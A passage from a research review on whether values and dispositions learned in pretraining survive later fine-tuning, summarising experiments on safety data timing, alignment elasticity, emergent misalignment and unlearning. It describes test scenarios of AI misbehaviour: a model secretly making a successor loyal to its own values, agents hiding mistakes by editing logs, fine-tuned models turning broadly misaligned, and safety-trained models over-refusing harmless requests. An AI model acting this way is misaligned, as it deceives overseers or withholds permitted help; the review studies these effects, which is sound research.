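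Harwani and Zheng found a similar handicap in language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Models that spent the first half of their training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended up worse at predicting English than models that began with English. This comparison is less clean because the models that began with English trained on much more English in total, although Harwani and Zheng say each half was long enough for learning to largely level off.

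Early training can help as well as harm. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) reports lasting gains in question answering for models trained on abstract, artificial data before language, though these gains, too, are in capabilities rather than values.

One could distinguish lost plasticity from a preference for what was learned first by teaching the household robot something unrelated to its old habits, such as stacking cups, and comparing it with a robot that has no earlier training. If the household robot learns much more slowly, it has lost plasticity. If it learns to stack cups and take the short route as fast as the other robot, but goes back to the long route in a new house, it has a preference for what it learned first.

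### When to start safety training

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, measured how often language models produce harmful text, which is closer to a disposition. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens (pieces of words). Some models trained only on safe text. For the others, they added rewritten harmful web pages from the start, after 20% of pretraining, or after 60%, with only safe text before that point. The rewritten pages explained why the content was dangerous, and the worst pages were turned into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In one version, they also scattered a special marker through the harmful passages.

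They tested two ways of generating text. One was ordinary sampling. The other, SafeBeam, develops several continuations at once and repeatedly drops the half that the model considers most likely to lead to the marker for harmful text. The best starting points were:

| Evaluation | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text straight after pretraining | After 20% or 60% | From the start |
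| Harmful text after instruction training | After 20% or 60% | From the start |
| Harmful text after further training on maths problems | After about 20% | From the start |
| Resistance to automatically optimised attacks | No clear difference | After 20% or 60% |
| Willingness to answer harmless requests | From the start or after 20%, by a small margin | Mixed |

In the last row, starting earlier made SafeBeam refuse harmless requests slightly more often, but a larger share of the answers it gave were helpful. Models that never received the additions were the least safe immediately after pretraining, even though all their training text was safe.

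Most of the split between the two columns makes sense if we separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. SafeBeam relies on the model's ability to recognise harmful text, and models that trained with the marker for longer had more practice at this. Sam and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could most easily separate safe from harmful text using the internal activations of models trained with the additions from the start. Ordinary sampling shows what a model tends to write without a filter, and here a somewhat later start was better. Sam and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a model may first need a general grasp of language if safety is to become more than a shallow rule. The attack results don't fit this pattern, because SafeBeam resisted attacks best after a later start.

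Starting earlier also meant more training with the additions. Models that started at once had 600 billion tokens of it, those that started after 20% of pretraining had 480 billion, and those that started after 60% had 240 billion. Sam and colleagues point out that more wasn't consistently safer, and conclude that timing must matter too. But results like these could also arise if there were a best amount and the models that started at once had exceeded it. The additions also continued to the end of pretraining in every case, so the experiment can't show whether the effects of early safety training would have lasted if the later part of pretraining had contained none.

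### The last half-billion tokens

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) directly tested the effect of the data used at the end of pretraining. They made six copies of a language model with 1 billion parameters that had trained on about 49 billion tokens. They then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source: ordinary web text, web text with a different quality filter, discussions of norms and AI conduct, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of them.

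All six copies then went through the same two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they learned to imitate example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they learned from pairs of answers to favour the more helpful one. This stage didn't target safety.

After the first stage, the copies were hard to tell apart. The web-text copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text copy 88.2%. Lu and colleagues then measured how much of this each copy lost in the second stage:

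$$\text{erosion} = \text{refusal rate before DPO} - \text{refusal rate after DPO}.$$

The web-text copy's refusal rate on harmful requests fell 32.2 percentage points to about 57%, and the safety-text copy's fell 24.0 points to about 64%. The rate fell 37.8 points in a copy fine-tuned without the extra 500 million tokens, so even web text offered a little protection.

The effect depended on the type of text. The discussions of norms contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text but had almost no overall effect, so the model wasn't simply copying phrases. Mathematics and filtered web text didn't help either. The result for the educational text is puzzling, because the copy trained on it ended up statistically indistinguishable from the safety-text copy, though it did badly on one of the three tests.

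In the order control, Lu and colleagues gave two further copies the same filtered web text and the same safety text, but in opposite orders. The table shows how many points of refusal each copy lost on the three tests:

| Last text before fine-tuning | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 | 32.2 |
| Safety text | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 | 24.0 |
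| Filtered web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 | 20.9 |
| Safety text, then filtered web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 | 35.9 |

The two copies in the last two rows had the same content in the same quantity, so only the order can explain the difference. Safety text helped when it came last but had no measurable effect when 500 million tokens of web text followed it.

The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning. When Lu and colleagues used it to teach two copies to find greatest common divisors, both learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and 6.1 points in the safety-text copy. In a different model, Pythia, DPO also reduced refusal much more after web text (25.3 points) than after safety text (10.5). Lu and colleagues don't know the mechanism. They ruled out the simplest one, that DPO had changed the safety-text copy less, because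 both copies' weights had changed by almost the same amount.

### Where the final-window effect vanishes

The protection depended on how large the final window was compared with the training before it. When the final 500 million tokens followed 49 billion, or about 1%, safety text preserved 9.1 more points of refusal than web text did (on a slightly different set of prompts). When Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens after 504 billion, or about 0.1%, the difference was 3.0 points, which is within the noise. After 4 trillion tokens, or about 0.01%, it was 0.5 points. Shrinking the window at the 49-billion mark had a similar effect. There, 50 million tokens of safety text gave a clear benefit, but 5 million gave almost none.

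Late data could still affect a model that has already trained on trillions of tokens. No model in this experiment trained on as much as 40 billion tokens of safety text, which is 1% of 4 trillion. On one of the tests, the 4-trillion-token copies also still refused over 99% of the requests after DPO, so there was little erosion to prevent on that test.

The surviving behaviour was closer to a habit of refusing than to a value. The copy trained on safety text also refused more harmless requests that only looked dangerous, and a separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in harmfulness between the two copies' outputs. In Pythia, however, safety text didn't increase unnecessary refusals, so this side effect may depend on the model.

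### Early exposure as protection

Other results seem to favour early data. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, trained language models first on general web text, then on a specialised subject such as music, and then on another subject such as chemistry. The last stage makes a model forget some of what it learned about music. They asked whether it would forget less if some of the music data had already appeared in the first stage.

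Earlier exposure did help, but the benefit wasn't visible at first. When Feng and colleagues continued the music stage until the model stopped improving, earlier exposure made almost no difference to how well the model predicted music. Only after the chemistry stage did tests show that models with more early exposure had forgotten less. Similarly, tests of Lu and colleagues' six copies after supervised fine-tuning didn't reveal which copy would lose more refusals later.

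The early group had trained on more music in total, so quantity could explain this result. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which every model trained on the music data exactly once, and only the split between the first two stages varied. Moving music data into pretraining made the models worse at music immediately after the second stage but better at it after the third. They conclude that it is best to put some of the data in each stage, because dedicated training builds immediate skill and earlier exposure makes it last. They suggest that a model that learns a subject alongside general text builds specialised features for it, which later training is less likely to disturb.

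Feng and colleagues cite earlier work that found an immediate benefit as well. Models that saw specialised data in pretraining did better in the specialty than models that saw it only in fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues note that specialised data can make a difference even when it makes up 1% to 2% of pretraining. Harwani and Zheng used a similar remedy for their language models' handicap. They replaced 30% of the training updates with updates on a small sample of the English text the models would see later, and the 1-billion-parameter models ended up better at English whichever material they had started with.

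These results are compatible with Lu and colleagues' order control because the experiments differed in both training schedule and what they measured. Feng and colleagues mixed music into pretraining, and most of their models trained on it again in the second stage. "Early" here means before post-training, not at the beginning of training. In the order control, the model trained on the safety text in one block and then on something else. Feng and colleagues measured a capability, predicting music, while the order control measured a disposition, refusing requests.

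### Training an agent for safety, then for helpfulness

Developers also train models to meet one standard of conduct and then another. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) studied how well the effects of the first training last through the second. The agents were four language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters that used simulated tools for office and household tasks. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's medicine but doesn't say how large. Before safety training, one model guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. Afterward, it asked the user for the dose.

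Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Plaut used DPO to train agents on one of these, on both in succession or on both at once. The persistence of safety training is the share of its effect that remains after helpfulness training:

$$\frac{\text{safety}(S \to H) - \text{safety}(H)}{\text{safety}(S) - \text{safety}(H)},$$

where $S$ and $H$ stand for safety and helpfulness training. If helpfulness training alone gave a safety score of 1.5 and safety training alone 2.5, an agent that had both and scored 2.34 would have a persistence of 84%.

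Plaut found that agents trained for both safety and helpfulness behaved mostly like agents trained only for safety, whichever training came first. When safety came first, 84% of its effect survived helpfulness training on average, at both of the settings tested for how far DPO could move a model. When helpfulness came first, only 11% of its effect survived safety training at one setting and 4% at the other, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. So neither the first nor the last stage of training always had the most influence.

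Plaut suggests that safe behaviour may already be close to the best nearby option for helpfulness, which would leave the second stage, helpfulness training, little to improve. The choice of training data may also help explain why the safe behaviour persisted. An agent that asks and offers clear options typically scores 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, while one that completes the task rashly scores 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. Plaut trained only on pairs of attempts whose scores differed by at least 2. Safety training would therefore include many pairs that favour asking over acting rashly, but helpfulness training would include few or none that favour the reverse. If the second stage hardly opposed the habit of asking, the habit's survival is much weaker evidence of persistence. Individual scores varied, so someone would need to check the pairs to know how much this explains.

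Plaut also hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. The original models already scored between about 2.2 and 2.7 out of 3 for helpfulness, so they had limited room to improve. The experiment covers one benchmark and one training method. Both training stages came after pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show how long a pretrained disposition would last.

### Earliness, recency, quantity or type

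The lasting effect that early timing best explains is a loss of the ability to learn, and this applies mainly to networks that are small for their task or have trained too many times on too little data. No experiment here shows that a disposition lasted because it was learned first. In the language-model experiments that seem to favour early data, the models started training on that data early and then either continued with it or returned to it later.

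The best-controlled evidence about a disposition supports recency. Lu and colleagues varied the order of the training data while keeping its content and quantity fixed. However, this evidence comes from one model with 1 billion parameters and two kinds of text, and later training didn't always override earlier training in Plaut's agents. The type of data, including how directly the second stage rewards giving up what the first stage taught, better explains Plaut's results. Type also mattered in Lu and colleagues' work, where final training windows of the same size and position protected refusals to very different degrees depending on the data they contained.

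The effect of recency depends on the amount of training, since a final window that was too small relative to the earlier training made no difference. The amount of data could also explain some of Sam and colleagues' results, because their models that started on safety data earlier received more of it.

In the hardest test of whether a pretrained disposition lasts, a model would acquire the disposition only at the beginning of pretraining, then train on a lot of other text, and then undergo fine-tuning that weakens it. The copy that Lu and colleagues trained on safety text first comes closest, although its safety text followed 49 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining. In that copy, 500 million tokens of web text were enough to cancel the protection.

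## What do language models show about values acquired in pretraining?

Most experiments on robots and game-playing agents measure skill. Researchers have come closer to measuring values in language models, which can answer questions about what they would do and what they prefer.

A language model in pretraining learns to predict the next piece of a text. Many texts record choices, such as a character in a novel returning a lost wallet, someone on a forum advising a stranger to lie to an insurer, or a chatbot in a news story covering up a mistake. Learning to predict such text is behaviour cloning with words instead of movements. By the end of pretraining, the model gives some probability to each way an AI assistant might react to being shut down, even though nobody has yet trained it to be an assistant. Tice and colleagues call this spread of probabilities the model's alignment prior.

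Pretraining a language model differs from training an agent through practice in an environment, because the model's predictions don't change what comes next in the text and no intrinsic reward favours staying alive or covering distance. The model also imitates millions of people who disagree with one another. It therefore learns something closer to a set of forecasts about many characters than to the habits of one agent, and the prompt does much to determine which character it imitates. A model can also learn from descriptions of how AI systems behave, and then behave as described when a prompt identifies it as an AI system. Language models therefore provide good evidence about imitation but little about curiosity or empowerment.

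### Adding stories about AI

Tice and colleagues trained four language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion more in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on selected data. The baseline model got this text unchanged. For the filtered model, the team removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed menacing machines, about 9% of the web text, and repeated some of the rest to make up the difference. The other two models got the baseline's text plus about 1% synthetic documents, written as news articles, research papers or science fiction, about an AI system in a high-stakes situation that takes a harmful option in one model's documents and decides against it in the other's.

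The team then asked 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered the situations in them. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the team wrote no documents for them.

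The table shows how often each model chose the harmful option. It also includes versions that were given synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in a short extra stage afterwards. The last column gives results after post-training, with a prompt that described the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

| Synthetic documents | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
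|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
| None, AI discussion removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
| Harmful AI, throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| Harmful AI, midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 42.3% |
| Harmful AI, after midtraining | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| Well-behaved AI, throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| Well-behaved AI, midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 13.8% |
| Well-behaved AI, after midtraining | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

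Examples of well-behaved AI cut harmful choices from 45% to 9%, and they worked just as well on the textbook questions. But the 45% baseline is close to the 50% a model would score by guessing, or by always picking the first option, since every question was asked in both orders. The baseline model's answers also depended more on the order of the options than the other models' did. It may have had hardly any preference, in which case the good examples created a preference rather than overcoming a bad one.

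All the models went through the same post-training, which consisted of 2.15 million example conversations followed by DPO on roughly 270,000 pairs of answers. Afterwards, the baseline chose the harmful option 34% of the time, and the model with good examples throughout did so 9% of the time. The gap between them had shrunk from 36 points to 24, so about two-thirds of it survived. Across the four prompts tested, the surviving share ranged from 61% to 81%. The post-training didn't work against good behaviour, since most of its data covered things like chat, maths and coding, and the small part about safety dealt largely with misuse. Ordinary post-training didn't bring the baseline up to the other model's level, but the experiment didn't test how well the good behaviour would survive training that rewarded deception.

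### The model that got better on bad examples

The results for documents about harmful AI fit poorly with the idea that a model simply becomes what it reads about. The model trained on them throughout pretraining was slightly worse than the baseline before post-training but clearly better afterwards, making harmful choices 21% of the time against the baseline's 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing plenty of bad behaviour early on may make it easier for post-training to target. That can't explain all of the improvement, because the model's rate of harmful choices had already fallen substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining. The team has no explanation for this earlier drop, which happened while the training text still contained the same share of harmful documents.

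As one would expect, models given the harmful documents only during or after midtraining chose the harmful option about 70% of the time, and they were still worse than the baseline after post-training. But they trained on only about 500 million tokens of these documents, roughly a tenth as many as the model that got them throughout, so both timing and quantity differed. Each version was also trained only once, so some of these differences might not reappear in a second run.

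Timing mattered less for good examples. Those added after midtraining almost eliminated harmful choices at first, which fits the evidence from final training windows that recent data have a strong effect. Post-training removed that advantage, leaving the model level with the one that had trained on good examples throughout.

### Love and freedom

Tice and colleagues set out to give their models different tendencies, whereas Christian and colleagues found an unplanned difference between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is. They then checked where words from two psychological dictionaries ranked, one covering agency (achieving one's own goals) and communion (relationships with others), and the other covering five moral concerns, including care and authority. They repeated this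 for ten leading reward models and 54 wordings of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing.

Relative to each other, the Llama-based models preferred agency words and the Gemma-based models preferred communion words, and these preferences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The reversal is important because a model that merely gave "success" a higher probability would rank it higher for both questions. The difference between the two groups is moderate. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

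To trace the difference back to pretraining, Christian and colleagues used the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty in reverse. If reward training turns a base policy into a new one, the ratio of the two policies' probabilities reveals the reward. The same calculation works for any two models, and gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Plain ratios exaggerate the importance of junk, since a meaningless token can easily be 1,000 times likelier in one model and still never appear. They therefore weighted each ratio by how likely the token is:

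$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are its probabilities under the two models. A word that goes from 10% to 40% scores 0.35, while a token that goes from one in a billion to one in a million scores about 0.000003. On this measure, "Freedom" was the word that most distinguished a small Llama model from a small Gemma one, and "Love" was the word that most distinguished Gemma from Llama. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of differently sized models, and the gap mostly grew with size.

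In Christian and colleagues' controlled retraining, roughly 100,000 preference comparisons largely closed the gap between Llama and Gemma. But the gap was still striking in a published pair of reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. The training method for that pair deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its biases too.

The retraining started from versions of Llama and Gemma that Meta and Google had already post-trained, so some of the gap could come from that post-training. The pretrained versions show the same pattern in their word probabilities, which makes pretraining the likely origin. But the experiments didn't vary the pretraining data, so they don't show what in pretraining made the two families differ.

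### Does a fine-tuned model spring back?

If post-training only covers over a pretrained tendency, further training might bring it back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity and offer a theory of it based on data compression. A model that gives a text probability $p$ can be used to encode the text in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so predicting well and compressing well amount to the same thing. Suppose a model has to compress a huge pretraining dataset $D_1$, a much smaller alignment dataset $D_2$ and a little new data $D_3$. As $D_3$ grows, the model compresses both of the older datasets less well, but not equally:

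$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}.$$

Here $\gamma_i$ measures how badly the model compresses dataset $i$, and $\Theta$ means "proportional to, within constant factors". If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times as large as the alignment dataset, the fit to the alignment data worsens on the order of 1,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force pulls on both and the weaker one stretches more.

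The theorem treats the model as if it had learned all three datasets together, each weighted by its size. It ignores the order of training, although order clearly mattered when Lu and colleagues swapped safety text and web text. It also assumes that the data has a particular statistical shape, an assumption Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation.

The first of two sets of experiments tested whether language models resist alignment. It fine-tuned three models in three equal steps, saved a copy after each step and had the copies write answers. In all 27 comparisons, training a later copy to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse, though some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). The loss also depends on how predictable each copy's answers are, so small differences are weak evidence of resistance.

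In the second test, Ji and colleagues looked for a rebound. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of desirable text, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on a larger number of desirable examples started out better, but fell faster and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, which they interpret as the model returning close to its pretrained state. The initial drop was faster in larger models, and in versions of one small model that had been pretrained on more data.

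Something other than a pull towards pretraining could produce the same rebound. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how the probability of an aligned answer, $S$, changes with each training step. One force comes from the new data and another from the model's own current outputs. In the simplest case, the second force is

$$-S\sum_i p_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_i q_i^2,$$

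where $p_i$ is the share of each option among the model's aligned answers and $q_i$ its share among the others. Suppose a model gives aligned answers 90% of the time, always in the same words, while its other answers are spread evenly over ten options. The force is $-0.9 + 0.01 = -0.89$, a strong push away from alignment. If its aligned answers were also spread over ten options, the force would be only $-0.08$. A model that gave the same harmful answer 90% of the time would experience an equally strong push towards alignment.

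The formula contains no term for the pretraining data, so a model can rebound simply because narrow fine-tuning made its answers extreme and uniform. Huang and colleagues observed reversals in several settings. They also found a lasting trace of earlier alignment. Models whose alignment had worn off relearned it faster than they had first learned it.

### Why one test found elasticity and another didn't

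Tice and colleagues looked for elasticity in their own models and didn't find it. They took the post-trained models and trained them further on multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. Whatever the pretraining mix, the models' rates of harmful choices generally stayed where post-training had left them. The two tests differ in almost every respect:

| | Ji and colleagues' rebound test | Tice and colleagues' test |
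|---|---|---|
| Earlier fine-tuning | 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one behaviour | Millions of varied conversations, then preference pairs |
| Further training | 100 to 2,000 examples | 1.86 million conversations |
| Relation to the behaviour tested | Directly opposed | Unrelated |
| Familiar to the model? | No, the opposite of what it had just learned | Largely |
| Measure | Scores for text the model writes | Choice between two options |

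The third row probably matters most. Training on unsafe answers would make a model less safe even if elasticity didn't exist, so Ji and colleagues' evidence for elasticity is how fast and how far the models' safety fell. Tice and colleagues' exercises did not directly train the models to choose differently.

The models' familiarity with the new data may also matter. They had trained on the multiple-choice questions in both midtraining and post-training, and the Python exercises came from the same collection as the post-training data. Ji and colleagues' theorem assumes a small amount of new data that is distinct from the old, but this data was neither small in amount nor distinct. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity to single examples and argues that the ones an aligned model predicts worst do most to trigger reversion. Familiar exercises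 would include few such examples.

Some of Tice and colleagues' models also had little room to revert to their pretrained behaviour. The baseline's rate could have risen by only about ten points, and the model trained on good examples throughout would have improved slightly by reverting. The model trained on harmful documents throughout is more informative, because post-training had lowered its rate by more than 20 points.

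There is reasonable evidence that a small amount of opposing training can quickly undo narrow fine-tuning. A stronger claim is that almost any further training pulls a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. That claim failed in the one test here that used unrelated data, although the test was easy for the models to pass.

### What supervised fine-tuning sets

The experiments above varied the pretraining or the base model. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) instead varied the fine-tuning and measured opinions. They asked models 550 open questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. They used GPT-4o to estimate the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and defined a model's value on a topic as the average of these probabilities.

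They fine-tuned four pretrained Llama and Qwen models on two collections of conversations, neither of which was meant to teach opinions. WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and 72% of its relevant examples are neutral. Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and answers, and 67% of its relevant examples are supportive. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by 1 point and of a supportive answer by 15.

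Preference training, which came next, usually changed less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets mostly express the same opinions and differ in style, so a model can learn little about values from them. The researchers call the resulting changes minimal, although one algorithm raised support on climate change by 27 points. They also built pairs of answers with opposite opinions. With these, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answers were preferred, but moved the model only part of the way toward opposition when the opposing answers were preferred. PPO, a reinforcement-learning method with a KL penalty, barely moved the model in either direction.

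Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports something similar for a commercial model. Most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't extend this claim to other companies' models. A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, reports that removing examples with undesirable properties from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. In those cases, the properties might come from pretraining or from less obvious features of the remaining examples.

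These results are compatible with those of Tice and colleagues, because a pretrained model's opinion on immigration can change quickly when thousands of fine-tuning examples express one, even unintentionally, while its tendency to choose deception or honesty can survive fine-tuning that hardly mentions either. Bhatia and colleagues leave the role of pretraining to future work. Their design can't measure it because they never gave the same model two different kinds of pretraining.

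### Pretraining and the spread of later misalignment

Models fine-tuned on narrow harmful examples sometimes begin to misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that no pretraining mix was consistently better than the others at limiting this. They fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and all four became broadly misaligned. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, even the model pretrained with good examples recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

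In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) did find an effect of pretraining, but in a much more artificial setting. They trained small models from scratch on an invented language in which every problem has two valid answers, such as the first or the last item in a sequence. They labelled one kind of answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", though neither is better. Misaligned answers made up between 32.5% and 100% of the answers in pretraining. They then trained every model on aligned answers only, before using eight updates to teach it misaligned answers to a single task in a single domain.

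On the easiest task, the models gave misaligned answers to 15% to 18% of the problems not used for the eight updates, whatever they had seen in pretraining. On the hardest task, this rate rose from about 7% to 15% as the misaligned share of pretraining increased. As a percentage of the rate on the problems used for the updates, it rose from 20% to 37%. Askin and colleagues suggest that models need earlier exposure to build the representations that let misalignment on a hard task spread.

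These figures may have a simpler explanation. They are total rates of misaligned answers, so they include any that the models were already giving before the last eight updates. A model pretrained entirely on misaligned answers may have kept giving some of them on the hardest task. Such persistence would be interesting in its own right, but it wouldn't mean that the new misalignment had spread further. Askin and colleagues consider it an open question whether natural language shows the same pattern, and Tice and colleagues' negative result is a reason to doubt that it does.

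### Values or learned answers?

Tice and colleagues checked their questions on GPT-5.2. It chose the harmful option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the questions have a clear harmful answer. It also shows that a capable model can give either answer, depending on the character in the prompt. For the smaller models, the test therefore measures which character they associate with the words "AI assistant".

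A stable default character could still amount to a value if it favoured the same outcomes in very different situations. The textbook questions are some evidence that it does, since no synthetic document covered them, but they closely resemble the article questions in subject and form. When Tice and colleagues tried fiction instead, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, harmful choices fell much less. The documents about well-behaved AI lowered the models' scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy on personality tests but hardly affected broader traits, and post-training removed most of the differences. The training seems to have taught the models how an AI should act in the dilemmas that safety researchers discuss, which is more than memorising answers but narrower than a general concern for honesty or for human control.

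Word rankings are less closely tied to conduct. The preference for agency or communion reverses when the question asks for the worst thing instead of the greatest, as it should if it reflects a value. Some other moral words fail this test. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based ones did for both questions, so the difference can't be a sign that they value authority more. It looks like a preference for the words themselves. Even preferences that look like values can change in strength when the same choice appears inside a news article or a school essay, as Trhlik and colleagues found with pairs of outcomes.

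Under the definition used here, a value must favour an outcome across varied means as well as varied situations. A test that has a model choose between A and B, or answer in one word, covers only one means. Tice and colleagues note that their models are too small for realistic tests with tools and long tasks. Researchers could take two larger models, one of them pretrained on examples of well-behaved AI, and set up office work in which an agent makes a serious mistake and can conceal it by editing a log, leaving it out of a report or blaming another program. If the model pretrained on the good examples avoided all three more often, including in kinds of work that its pretraining documents never mentioned, that would be much better evidence that pretraining had given it a value.

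## Can an unwanted pretrained disposition be removed?

Suppose the household robot learned partly from recordings made in one hectic home, where people always hurried past the vases, and it now takes the short route everywhere. Its new owner wants that to change. Long training on something else might erase the habit by accident, but it could erase useful skills too. Removing the habit on purpose could mean three different things:

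| Aim | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Stop the hurrying in known rooms | How often the robot hurries in those rooms |
| Remove the influence of the hectic home | How the robot differs from an otherwise identical one that never saw those recordings |
| Change the tendency to hurry past fragile things | What the robot does in new rooms, with other fragile objects and other ways to spare them |

Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others. A robot that is careful in every tested room may still rush through a new one. And even if a robot retains nothing it learned from the hectic home, it may still hurry if people in the other recordings hurried too.

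### Forgetting a place

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Unlearning*, wanted agents to forget a whole environment, for example because a homeowner had withdrawn permission to use its data. They defined forgetting as performing worse there. In the simpler of their two methods, the agent wanders through the environment at random and records what happens. It then trains to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \in \text{forget}}\Big[\max_a |Q'(s,a)|\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{s \notin \text{forget}}\Big[\max_a |Q'(s,a) - Q(s,a)|\Big],$$

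where $Q$ stands for the original action values and $Q'$ for the new ones. The first term pushes every value in the unwanted environment towards zero, which leaves the agent with little reason to prefer one action to another. The second term holds the values elsewhere in place.

The other method trains a second program to alter the unwanted environment, for example by adding fake obstacles. The agent then trains in the altered version. The program earns a reward for changing the agent's behaviour there while leaving its performance elsewhere intact. The cycle then repeats.

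In a small grid world, the first method raised the average number of steps to the goal from 19.3 to 55.8 in the unwanted environment and changed it little in the others. In a film recommender, accuracy for the user who had withdrawn fell from 92% to 69% with the first method and 64% with the second, while accuracy for everyone else stayed at about 91%. Both methods took about a tenth as long as retraining from scratch, but they also caused harm in a simulated aircraft landing, where collisions tripled.

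Ye and colleagues also retrained an agent from scratch without the unwanted environment. It did nearly as well there as the original agent, because it had learned elsewhere to avoid obstacles and head for the goal. They count this as a failure to forget, but it may be their most important result for understanding dispositions. It shows that an agent that needs 55.8 steps in that environment has not been returned to the state it would have been in without the experience, because its training has made it less competent there than an agent that had never seen the environment. The result also shows that deleting an experience need not delete the behaviour, since other experiences may teach the same thing.

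### Forgetting recordings

Gong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *TRAJDELETER*, adapted the idea to offline agents and their recordings. For 8,000 steps, the policy trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \in \text{keep}}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s \in \text{forget}}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))\big],$$

so it aims for high returns in situations from the recordings it should keep, and low returns in situations from those it should forget. For another 2,000 steps, it trains on the kept recordings alone, to bring its value estimates back into line with the original agent's. When the researchers skipped this second phase, the one-legged hopper lost more than a third of its return on average.

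An auditing program checks whether an unlearned agent has forgotten a recording. It fine-tunes several copies of the original agent on all the recordings, so the copies have certainly trained on the one in question. It then compares the values that the copies and the unlearned agent assign to each step of that recording. If the unlearned agent's values are an outlier, the program counts the recording as forgotten.

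The tests covered three simulated bodies and six offline algorithms, and agents had to forget 1% or 5% of the recordings. By the auditor's count, they forgot between 91% and more than 99% of these on average, depending on the body. Agents that were simply trained further on the kept recordings forgot 26% to 56%. The unlearned agents' returns were within about 2% of those of retrained agents. Unlearning took three minutes of training, while retraining took more than three hours.

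One algorithm, PLAS-P, was an exception. On two of the bodies, its agents still seemed to remember 40% to 61% of the recordings. Gong and colleagues suggest that errors by the auditor are the cause, since it often misses recordings that a PLAS-P hopper did train on. But missing recordings would make forgetting look more complete than it was, so it can't explain these results.

The larger problem is that the auditor examines value estimates, which the forgetting phase directly changes. An agent can therefore pass even if it retains everything else it learned from the recordings it was meant to forget. Those recordings also came from the same policy as the ones to keep, so any tendency the two sets shared was still in the training data.

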